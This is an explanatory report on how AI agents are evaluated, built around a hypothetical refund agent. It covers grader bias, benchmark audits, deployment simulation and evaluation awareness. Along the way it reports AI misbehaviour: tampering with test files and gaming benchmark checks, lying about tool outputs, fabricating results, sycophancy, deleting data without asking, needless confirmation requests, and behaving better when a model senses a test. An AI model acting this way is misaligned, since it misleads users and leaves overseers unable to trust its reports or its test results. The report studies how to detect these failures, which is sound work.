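A grader may give its own family's output a high score because the output is better, so the score alone doesn't prove favouritism. To test for favouritism, a team could build the refund agent on two models, A and B, collect 50 conversations from each version that people have judged bad, and have both models grade all 100. Suppose grader A passes 15 of A's bad conversations and 5 of B's, while grader B passes 8 of A's and 7 of B's. Grader B passes one more of A's than of B's, which suggests that A's are slightly harder to detect. Grader A passes ten more, so after subtracting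 that one, about nine of A's 50 probably passed because A was grading its own work.

### One model for the agent, the tests and the grades

The risk of shared errors is greatest when one model family supplies the agent, the tests and the grader. Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, but the model interprets this as 30 days from the order. The agent refuses a customer who received the bottle 5 days after ordering it and asks to return it on day 33. The same model writes a test with refusal as the expected result and, as the grader, marks the refusal as correct. Ten thousand such tests would all pass, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.03% on a failure rate that could be many times higher.

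A grader from another company might interpret the policy correctly, so it is worth trying. But if the policy says only "within 30 days", both models may guess wrong. Ron and colleagues traced some of their failures to a similar ambiguity in a specification, which didn't define how to compare two angles. In such cases, agreement between models is evidence of how models interpret the policy, and the team still needs another source for what the shop meant.

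### Which oracles are independent

Running a program shows what it does, regardless of what any grader believes. If the agent's refund function returns $540.40 for the $54.04 bottle, running it will show that amount. But the expected result can be wrong for the same reason as the program, for example when one model misunderstands the task and writes both. Knight and Leveson therefore used a reference program that had already gone through several million test cases, and Ron and colleagues checked their reference program with 82 dedicated tests.

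External records are independent as long as the agent doesn't write them. Besides the payments database, the shop could use the courier's records, which show when the bottle arrived. A "refund sent" note on the order is no better evidence than the agent's own message if the agent wrote it. An engineer has to connect such records to the tests once, and after that each check takes almost no further work.

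A formal proof can be checked independently of the model that wrote it, because a small separate program verifies every step. People still have to read the statement it proves. For example, a proof that no single refund exceeds the amount paid does not rule out refunding the same bottle twice. A person can find that gap by reading the one-line statement, which takes far less time than reviewing the code or the proof.

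People are independent judges if they form their own view before they see the model's. In the *SynthAVE* audit, a second expert labelled the same 400 cases without seeing the panel's verdicts or the first expert's labels. The two experts agreed on 395 of them. The first expert, who had seen the panel's verdicts, disagreed with 12 of them, and the second disagreed with 5, so there is no sign that seeing the verdicts made the first expert too agreeable. But these were mostly factual questions about products. People may be easier to sway when they judge which of two answers is better, like the voters who reconsidered after reading GPT-4's explanation.

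Judging a refund conversation takes a reviewer two minutes, and hiding the grader's verdict adds no time. The reviewer should also work from the shop's actual policy. If reviewers use a policy summary that the model wrote, and it wrongly gives the refund deadline as "30 days from the order", they will approve the same wrong refusals as the grader.

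## Audits of automatic tests by expert reviewers

Tests that run code can be wrong whether a model or a person wrote them, and several organisations have asked experts to check what they accept and reject. Most of these audits concern coding benchmarks, in which an agent must fix a bug or add a feature in an existing program. The best-known benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects. For each problem, the agent writes a *patch* (a set of changes to the code), and the benchmark runs unit tests on the result. People had screened these tests beforehand to remove any that would reject valid fixes.

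### Patches that passed the tests

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, would accept these patches. It recruited four active maintainers. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the other two on Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's problems and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

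The maintainers said whether they would accept each patch or request changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written the patch. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, of which they accepted only 68%. Maintainers evidently differ in taste, or change their minds, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%.

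On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures are enough to work out the underlying rates. If A is the average pass rate on the tests, then

A − 24.2 = (A − 34.9) / 0.68,

which gives an A of about 58%. The maintainers would therefore have accepted about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after the adjustment. Put another way, they accepted about two in five of the patches that passed the tests, compared with two in three of the human ones.

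The same figures give a rough estimate of the tests' sensitivity. By the maintainers' adjusted standard, 67% of patches were unacceptable, and the tests rejected 42% of all patches. If nearly everything the tests rejected was bad, they caught a little under two thirds of the bad patches. That is better than the 36% for the database check in CXBench, but low for tests that people had vetted.

METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which comes from only 47 patches. The true baseline could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so that figure may partly reflect one strict reviewer.

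### Broken code and untidy code

A maintainer's rejection clearly shows that the tests were wrong only if the patch doesn't work. METR's maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to fix the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. In the first two cases, the tests made an oracle error, because they accepted a faulty program. But unit tests don't measure readability, so a rejection for style shows only that the maintainers wanted something that no test checked.

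The reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing patches didn't do what they were supposed to. On many problems where earlier models had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 fell short only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 wrote much worse code than the Anthropic models by this measure. For the later models, style probably accounted for a good part of the gap.

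METR also tried a looser standard, which counted a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. This reduced the unadjusted gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so nearly finished patches accounted for about a third of it. Some of the patches further from acceptable may have had only stylistic problems, though.

Studies that look only at whether code works tend to find fewer errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks without a correct patch. That figure is hard to compare with METR's because the study counted tasks rather than patches and could include only the errors that its own methods detected. Even errors of that size made 24% of the top 50 places on the public leaderboard wrong.

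METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise the patch after reading the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The study used one benchmark and one piece of software for running the agents, and all the models it tested are well behind current ones. The reviews weren't fully realistic, because the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches.

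METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and checked this with 31 such patches for 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem. This is weak evidence that the tests were rarely too strict, because one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 16% and METR hadn't picked the patches at random.

### Tests that reject correct work

Excessive strictness was a serious problem in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic coding tasks. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, after an earlier audit concluded that design faults and contamination (models having already seen the problems or their solutions in training) had made Verified's scores nearly meaningless. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in 2026, and its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that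 about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

The audit began with an automatic filter, which read each task's instructions, tests and attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two separate ways. In one, AI agents examined each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often clarifies a vague instruction. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and decided whether the task was broken. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

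In the other review, five experienced software engineers judged each flagged task. They formed their own view from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. The refund agent's tests could have all of them:

| Fault | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| An overly strict test enforces details that the instructions never gave | The test requires the note "item defective", and the agent writes "bottle leaks" | Rejects correct work |
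| An underspecified prompt omits something that the test requires | The test expects a postage refund that the policy doesn't mention | Rejects correct work |
| A low-coverage test checks only part of the task | The test checks the amount but not whether the customer agreed to the return | Accepts faulty work |
| A misleading prompt contradicts the test | The instructions say to refund the card, and the test expects store credit | Rejects correct work |

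Many of these faults come from how the benchmark was built. It takes its tasks from the history of real projects, where a programmer often wrote the tests to check one particular change. Such tests can easily reject another solution that works just as well. The original contributors could also ask each other about a vague description, which an agent in a benchmark can't do.

A high benchmark score doesn't show that the tests are sound. The best score on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, even though an estimated 30% of its tasks are broken. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so it must pass at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks in the smaller count. Low-coverage tests can account for about 30 of these passes. The others are harder to explain, but a model can pass an overly strict test by happening to choose the same details as the original programmer, or by remembering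 the solution from training.

The true share of broken tasks could also be higher, because the engineers didn't review the other 445. The filter was probably better at finding tests that are too strict than too lenient, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that accepts everything produces none.

### An agent that did nothing

Checks on the final state of a database can also be too lenient. τ-bench, the benchmark with the refund agent, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable plane ticket. The correct final state for these tasks is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that an agent that returns empty responses therefore passes all of them. This agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, slightly more than an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. It would score 6% on the retail tasks.

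A good agent would refuse those requests for the right reason, so this doesn't mean its airline score is 38 points too high. But the check gives a correct refusal and a crash the same result. To distinguish them, a team could also require the agent to look up the ticket's rules and tell the customer why the ticket can't be changed. The log of tool calls can confirm the lookup, but checking the explanation may require a grader.

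An agent could also pass some tasks by printing the entire database. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the benchmark checked only whether the agent's reply contained a piece of text from the database. In a real shop, printing the database would be a serious leak of customers' data.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven had flawed checks on the outcome, and seven had flawed tasks, such as ones that were impossible or had a shortcut. In SWE-Lancer, for example, agents could overwrite the files that contained the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, generated many random inputs but varied only the numbers, not the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so it overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. The property-based tests that never generated zero or a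 negative number had the same weakness.

A check can also measure the wrong thing when it reads an independent record. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. In one kind of attack, the agent guesses something about the site's database and sends a command that makes the database pause if the guess is right, so the agent can tell from the delay. The benchmark looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log, but an agent could pass this check by putting the word anywhere in its request, without making the database pause. Correcting the check lowered measured performance by 32.5 points.

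Tests can also become too strict over time. OSWorld tests agents on computer tasks, some of which use live websites. When those sites changed their layout or addresses, 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks stopped working, and one leading agent's score on that section was 28 points too low. The refund agent's tests could fail in the same way if the shop renames a field in its order database.

These problems persist. The research group Epoch AI now reviews other groups' benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a batch of reviews from October 2026. One benchmark passed, three were flawed, and four didn't come with enough information for a verdict.

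### Grading real work by hand

Much professional work has no executable test, so a person has to judge it. Epoch AI tried this with its own work in October 2026, when it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing charts, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background information as a new employee would, and had one attempt with no human help.

Epoch graded the models' work against the standards it applies to its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. They add that Epoch would have rejected the work or asked for changes on every task if a colleague had submitted it.

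One of the failures would have been hard for an automatic test to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A simple check could have confirmed only that the experiment had run and produced a report, and it took somebody who understood the experiment to see that the conclusion was wrong.

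In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie for first on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, but when graded by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

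A team choosing between these two models by the index would have had no reason to prefer either. The benchmarks in the index may still grade correctly, since they mostly contain different tasks, and benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. The 17-point difference is also uncertain. With only 11 tasks, as in October, it could come from just two tasks on which one model met every requirement and the other met none.

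Using a model for this grading would be cheaper, but Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives another reason for keeping human graders on its tests, which use real work projects. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a fake 3D render, which graders could catch only by opening the project file and inspecting the geometry. A model that can't operate the 3D software reliably enough to do the job can't make this check either. Automatic graders come closer to human graders on some other tasks. On OpenAI's GDPval, a set of professional tasks, the automatic grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other.

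### Reviewers' time

Checking tests properly is slow. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* reports that people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark developed with unusual care. At that rate, reviewing the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro would take one person about 2,200 hours, or more than a year of work.

Models can reduce this work by selecting what people review. With OpenAI's filter, five engineers each had to judge 286 tasks instead of 731, which cut the audit from 3,655 individual reviews to 1,430, or by about 61%. The engineers judged 87% of the flagged tasks to be broken, so little of their effort went on false alarms.

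Researchers at Stanford University (2025) got a similar result with a simpler first step. They used statistics to find questions that an unusually large number of models got wrong, then had a language model assess which ones deserved human review. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions picked out this way were flawed. In one case, correcting the questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. But the 84% figure doesn't measure how many flawed questions the method missed.

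In OpenAI's other review, AI agents also did most of the judging. This review needed one researcher to read summaries instead of five engineers to study each task, and it found 200 broken tasks, compared with the engineers' 249. The largest difference was in low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). Some of this difference may come from labelling, because the engineers often found several faults in the same task. Still, the agents' weakness here matters to a team that wants to show that failures are rare, because low-coverage tests can miss failures.

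Some checks need hardly any reviewing. A team can run its tests on an agent that does nothing and on another that prints everything it can find, then look into any test that either one passes. It can also run a known correct solution, which should pass every test. Zhu and colleagues recommend supplying such a solution with a benchmark, and investigating when agents fail an easy task or pass only the difficult ones. They found another fault in CVE-Bench because agents passed one kind of attack in every trial run. The agents had found a shortcut through the network, and closing it lowered their success rate by 10 points.

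To find faults that these checks miss, the refund team could have a specialist read a random sample of 100 conversations that passed the database check. At two minutes each, this takes a little over three hours. If all 100 are good, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 3% of passing conversations are bad. In another hour, the specialist could read 30 conversations that failed, to check whether the tests reject refunds that the shop would have been willing to pay.

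## Studies that replay real user conversations

Before a shop moves its refund agent to a new model, it can use old conversations to find out how the new model would treat the same customers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method, called *deployment simulation*, on ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A new model replies to messages that real users sent to an older one, and the developer uses the replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. The researchers worked at OpenAI, which has access to the conversations.

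### How the method works

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
3. An automatic audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer wasn't already tracking.
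4. The developer adds any new kind to its list and fixes the instructions of a model-based grader for each one. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that fault.
5. After the release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real replies and compares the rates.

Suppose a customer asked the old refund agent, "I've thrown away the box. Can I still return the bottle?" The new agent receives the conversation up to that question and writes its own answer. Nobody knows how the customer would have reacted to a different answer, so the simulation covers one reply at a time and can miss mistakes that build up over several replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

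Replayed messages occur in roughly the proportions of real use, so the team doesn't have to guess how many customers pay with gift cards. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes building the infrastructure as a one-time effort, after which each release can reuse the graders. It says traditional tests take much more manual work because people have to design the prompts.

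### Four releases and 20 faults

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involve deception, such as inventing the output of a software tool. GPT-5 graded the replies for all 20.

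The researchers compared the forecasts with those from two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that earlier models answered badly. OpenAI publishes models' scores on them in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. The other assumes that each fault will be as common as it was in the previous model.

### Which faults become more common

The researchers could compare simulation with the challenging prompts for nine kinds of prohibited content across three model changes, which gives 27 cases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common.

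| Cases | Simulation | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All cases | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

Among all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, simulation got the direction right for 84% of the changes of at least 1.5 times.

The first row makes the method look slightly better than it is, because developers don't know before a release which rates will change that much. They can only go by the size of the predicted change. In the published rates, simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in about 12 of the 27 cases, and it got the direction right in all but two of those.

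Simulation's lead in the first row comes from five cases. Three of them concern extremist content, where every model scored perfectly on the challenging prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong. The real rates were only a few replies in 100,000, and a small set of prompts that every model passes can't detect changes in a fault that rare.

### How close the forecasts were

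OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would thus be 15 or 6.7. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | Rate in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
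| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

GPT-5.4 lied about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. Developers would want to know about such an increase before release, but they can't predict one by assuming that old rates will persist.

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while appearing to search for information. Simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

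Overall, simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would persist. The researchers gave each forecast q the score

−[K ln q + (N − K) ln(1 − q)] / N,

where K of N real replies had the fault. A forecast gets a higher, and therefore worse, score the more surprising it makes the real count. Simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test for an improvement gave p = 0.66. Common faults dominate this average. Fabricated facts alone cost simulation more than its whole deficit, and lying about tools won nearly as much back. With so few faults deciding the result, it doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

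The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some faults are over 100 times as common as others and most stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both. Simulation was closer on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but this comparison favours simulation because it includes only faults where assuming no change does badly.

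### Forecasts revised after the release

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. Afterwards they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The new forecasts were therefore blind to the outcome but not complete before the release. Once the researchers had seen the outcome, they found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods. Correcting both made simulation look worse. The p-values for the three stages were:

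| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against the challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered on 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either method. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcome.

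### Forecasting a grader's verdicts

The same model-based graders score the simulated and real replies, so the study tests how well simulation predicts the graders' verdicts. If a grader misses half of the hateful replies in each set, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

False alarms can also make a real change look smaller. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 30 good replies in 100,000, and the true rate of a fault doubles from 5 to 10. The flagged rate rises from 35 to 40, so the fault appears to have increased by only 14%. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but measuring faults this rare requires a very accurate grader. Even a grader with 99.96% specificity would produce about 40 false alarms in 100,000 replies, which equals the total rate of flags for hate in GPT-5.4's real traffic.

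Graders for the deceptive faults also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. If a new model reveals less in its reasoning, the forecast and the measured rate could both fall even if the model deceives users as often as the previous one did.

To find such errors, people have to read a sample of both flagged and passed replies and repeat the work for each new model.

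### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can fail because users have started asking for different things, or because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply to messages from its own real conversations. The requests are then the same in the simulation and in reality, so any remaining difference comes mostly from the simulation.

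The largest errors came from the simulation. A perfect simulation would have reduced the worst error from 21 times to about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. Using only the most recent conversations would probably also have improved the forecasts. Rates often changed more between weeks of one model's deployment than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the product.

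OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, instead of with the old model's real rate, to cancel some of the simulation's errors. If the simulation always halves a rate, for example, the ratio between the two models is still right. On this basis OpenAI predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses about mental health would fall by about 40%. It used a significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for multiple comparisons, so if it tested ten faults and none had changed in frequency, on average one would still look significant by chance.

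A developer can easily lose the final check, the comparison of forecasts with real rates. The same system card reports that OpenAI had changed its simulation too much since the previous release to make that comparison fairly for GPT-5.5.

### Searching for new faults

The audit in step three looks for faults that nobody has a grader for yet. It found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The researchers assumed that the audit detects every new fault that appears at least ten times, and calculated how common a fault could be and still go undetected. A fault that occurs in 0.003% of replies should appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is under 0.5%.

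The evidence for that assumption is weak. The researchers' audit of a simulation of GPT-5.1 found calculator hacking, which was new in that model. But this was a single fault, the most common misaligned behaviour in the study, and the researchers already knew about it. Automatic searches can also miss cases because they leave out data. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, but the search left out a set of transcripts, one of which contained another such case.

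### Conversations that look like tests

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. If the refund agent follows the policy more carefully during tests, its failure rate will be lower in tests than in real use. Suppose it detects that 90% of generated conversations are tests and never misbehaves in those. Then only 30 of 300 clean tests are evidence of its normal behaviour, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on its failure rate in real use, instead of 1%.

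Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations, its simulated replies to the same kind of messages, and its runs on traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each conversation as real or a test. Other graders checked for *metagaming* (reasoning about how the developer will grade or monitor the model) and for reasoning about being tested for alignment.

| | Real conversations | Simulated | Traditional tests |
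|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.84% to 76% |

The detector's near-perfect score comes largely from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. One of the tests was a mathematics exam, and recognising an exam doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. The figures for alignment tests are more troubling, because those tests measure misbehaviour directly. None of the traditional tests in this comparison used OpenAI's challenging prompts, which also come from real conversations and probably look more natural.

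The simulated conversations in this experiment also contained GPT-5.2's own earlier replies. A new model that continues an older model's conversation might notice the difference in style, so the result may be a little optimistic.

Replaying conversations is one way to avoid the problem, and making artificial tests more realistic is another. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether coding agents sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models were close to chance at telling its test runs from real use of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. But some tasks may look like tests however realistic the setting, because the risks they test for arise only in situations where nobody uses models yet. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that whether models recognised a test depended on how plausible the task was, not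 on how realistic the scenario looked. Replayed conversations are realistic, but they reveal little about disastrous behaviour because ordinary users rarely give a model the chance to do something disastrous.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Recognising a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal activations to make them more or less aware of being tested. Making Qwen3 less aware raised its compliance with harmful requests from 20% to 42%. Making another model, QwQ, more aware also raised compliance, from 36% to 56%, possibly because it treated the requests as harmless exercises.

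Anthropic did a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, described the result in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The model said much less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this happened only in some cases. Changing activations can also have side effects, so reduced awareness may not explain all of the extra misbehaviour.

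Other researchers edited the models' reasoning instead. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of open models and found little effect on behaviour. But Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety benchmark.

These edits change only what a model writes about being tested, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. After Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on documents about how evaluations work, the models scored better on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test. Anthropic also found that its model Mythos 5 often recognised tests but did not always write that it had. Counting a model's remarks about being tested therefore gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test.

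Some evaluators have decided that their results are hard to use when the model recognises the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The news site Transformer reported that Apollo saw little misbehaviour when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026 but did not consider this substantial evidence either way, because the model recognised the tests so often.

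### Replaying agents that use tools

An agent's actions depend on the state of other systems, which will have changed by the time of the replay. If the refund team replays last month's request to return the bottle against today's database, the order will already show a refund, so a good agent would refuse to pay again. If the agent can reach the live payment system, a replay could also send real money.

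Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having a second model simulate the results of tool calls. They took about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4 and replayed them with GPT-5.5. The simulator could read the original run and a database of past tool calls, and it could run commands on a copy of the code from that time. It also had read-only access to network services.

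To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this information, and 49.5% when it had all of it. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, so another judge might have detected more differences. When OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 with the newer model as judge, the judge chose the simulated run 42% of the time.

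Some evidence suggests that the forecasts are useful, although a convincing simulation doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. For GPT-5.6, simulation predicted an increase in actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its employees used the model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation of GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6. It is also less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so if the grader relied on that reasoning, the real improvement could be smaller. OpenAI warned in a later addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

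The refund team has an easier job than OpenAI, because its agent has only 15 tools. An engineer could restore a copy of the order database from just before each customer's message and connect it to a fake payment system. The new agent would then get correct results even for orders the old agent never looked up, and a model wouldn't have to invent them.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so OpenAI tested a public alternative, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish them. OpenAI had three GPT-5 models each answer 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates of how often the models had each fault were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. Replaying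 WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have more of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The results are surprisingly good given that the conversations are two to three years old and mostly very short. In Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, about 3% of the sample contained only a greeting. But errors were far larger for the six faults most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. An outside evaluator could therefore use WildChat to learn something about a chatbot, but much less about an agent that handles refunds.

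Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the deceptive faults from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened most, which makes sense because a grader may need the reasoning to know that the model was unsure.

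Public conversations also let anyone compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat messages, and GPT-5.4 judged the answers. For the 11 models with published scores from Anthropic's Petri, their ranking almost matched Petri's, with a correlation of 0.97. This is surprising, because Petri creates scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, while WildChat is mostly ordinary chat. Both rankings may reflect a model's general quality. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share that bias.

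### Conversations that nobody can replay

Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can use. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats, business customers' conversations and conversations with attachments. If the refund team left out conversations with attachments, it would lose every one in which a customer sent a photo of a leaking bottle, and those may be the hardest cases.

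Replay is also likely to miss failures that are very rare relative to the sample size. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling to find such failures.

Old conversations also provide little evidence about new uses, such as the shop's tent rentals, and customers may begin to ask a more capable agent for things they would never have asked of the old one. OpenAI had to pause its own employees' use of a model built for long tasks after the model caused several incidents. It then built tests from the failures it had seen, and found that doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

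## Incident reports and surveys of working teams

When a fault reaches users, the developer sometimes publishes an account of which checks missed it and how staff found it. These accounts are a selected sample, because they leave out faults that tests caught before release and faults that nobody noticed. If a company's tests catch 99 faults out of 100, any incident report it publishes will be about the one they missed. Published incidents can therefore show some of the ways a check fails, but not how often it fails.

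### The over-flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

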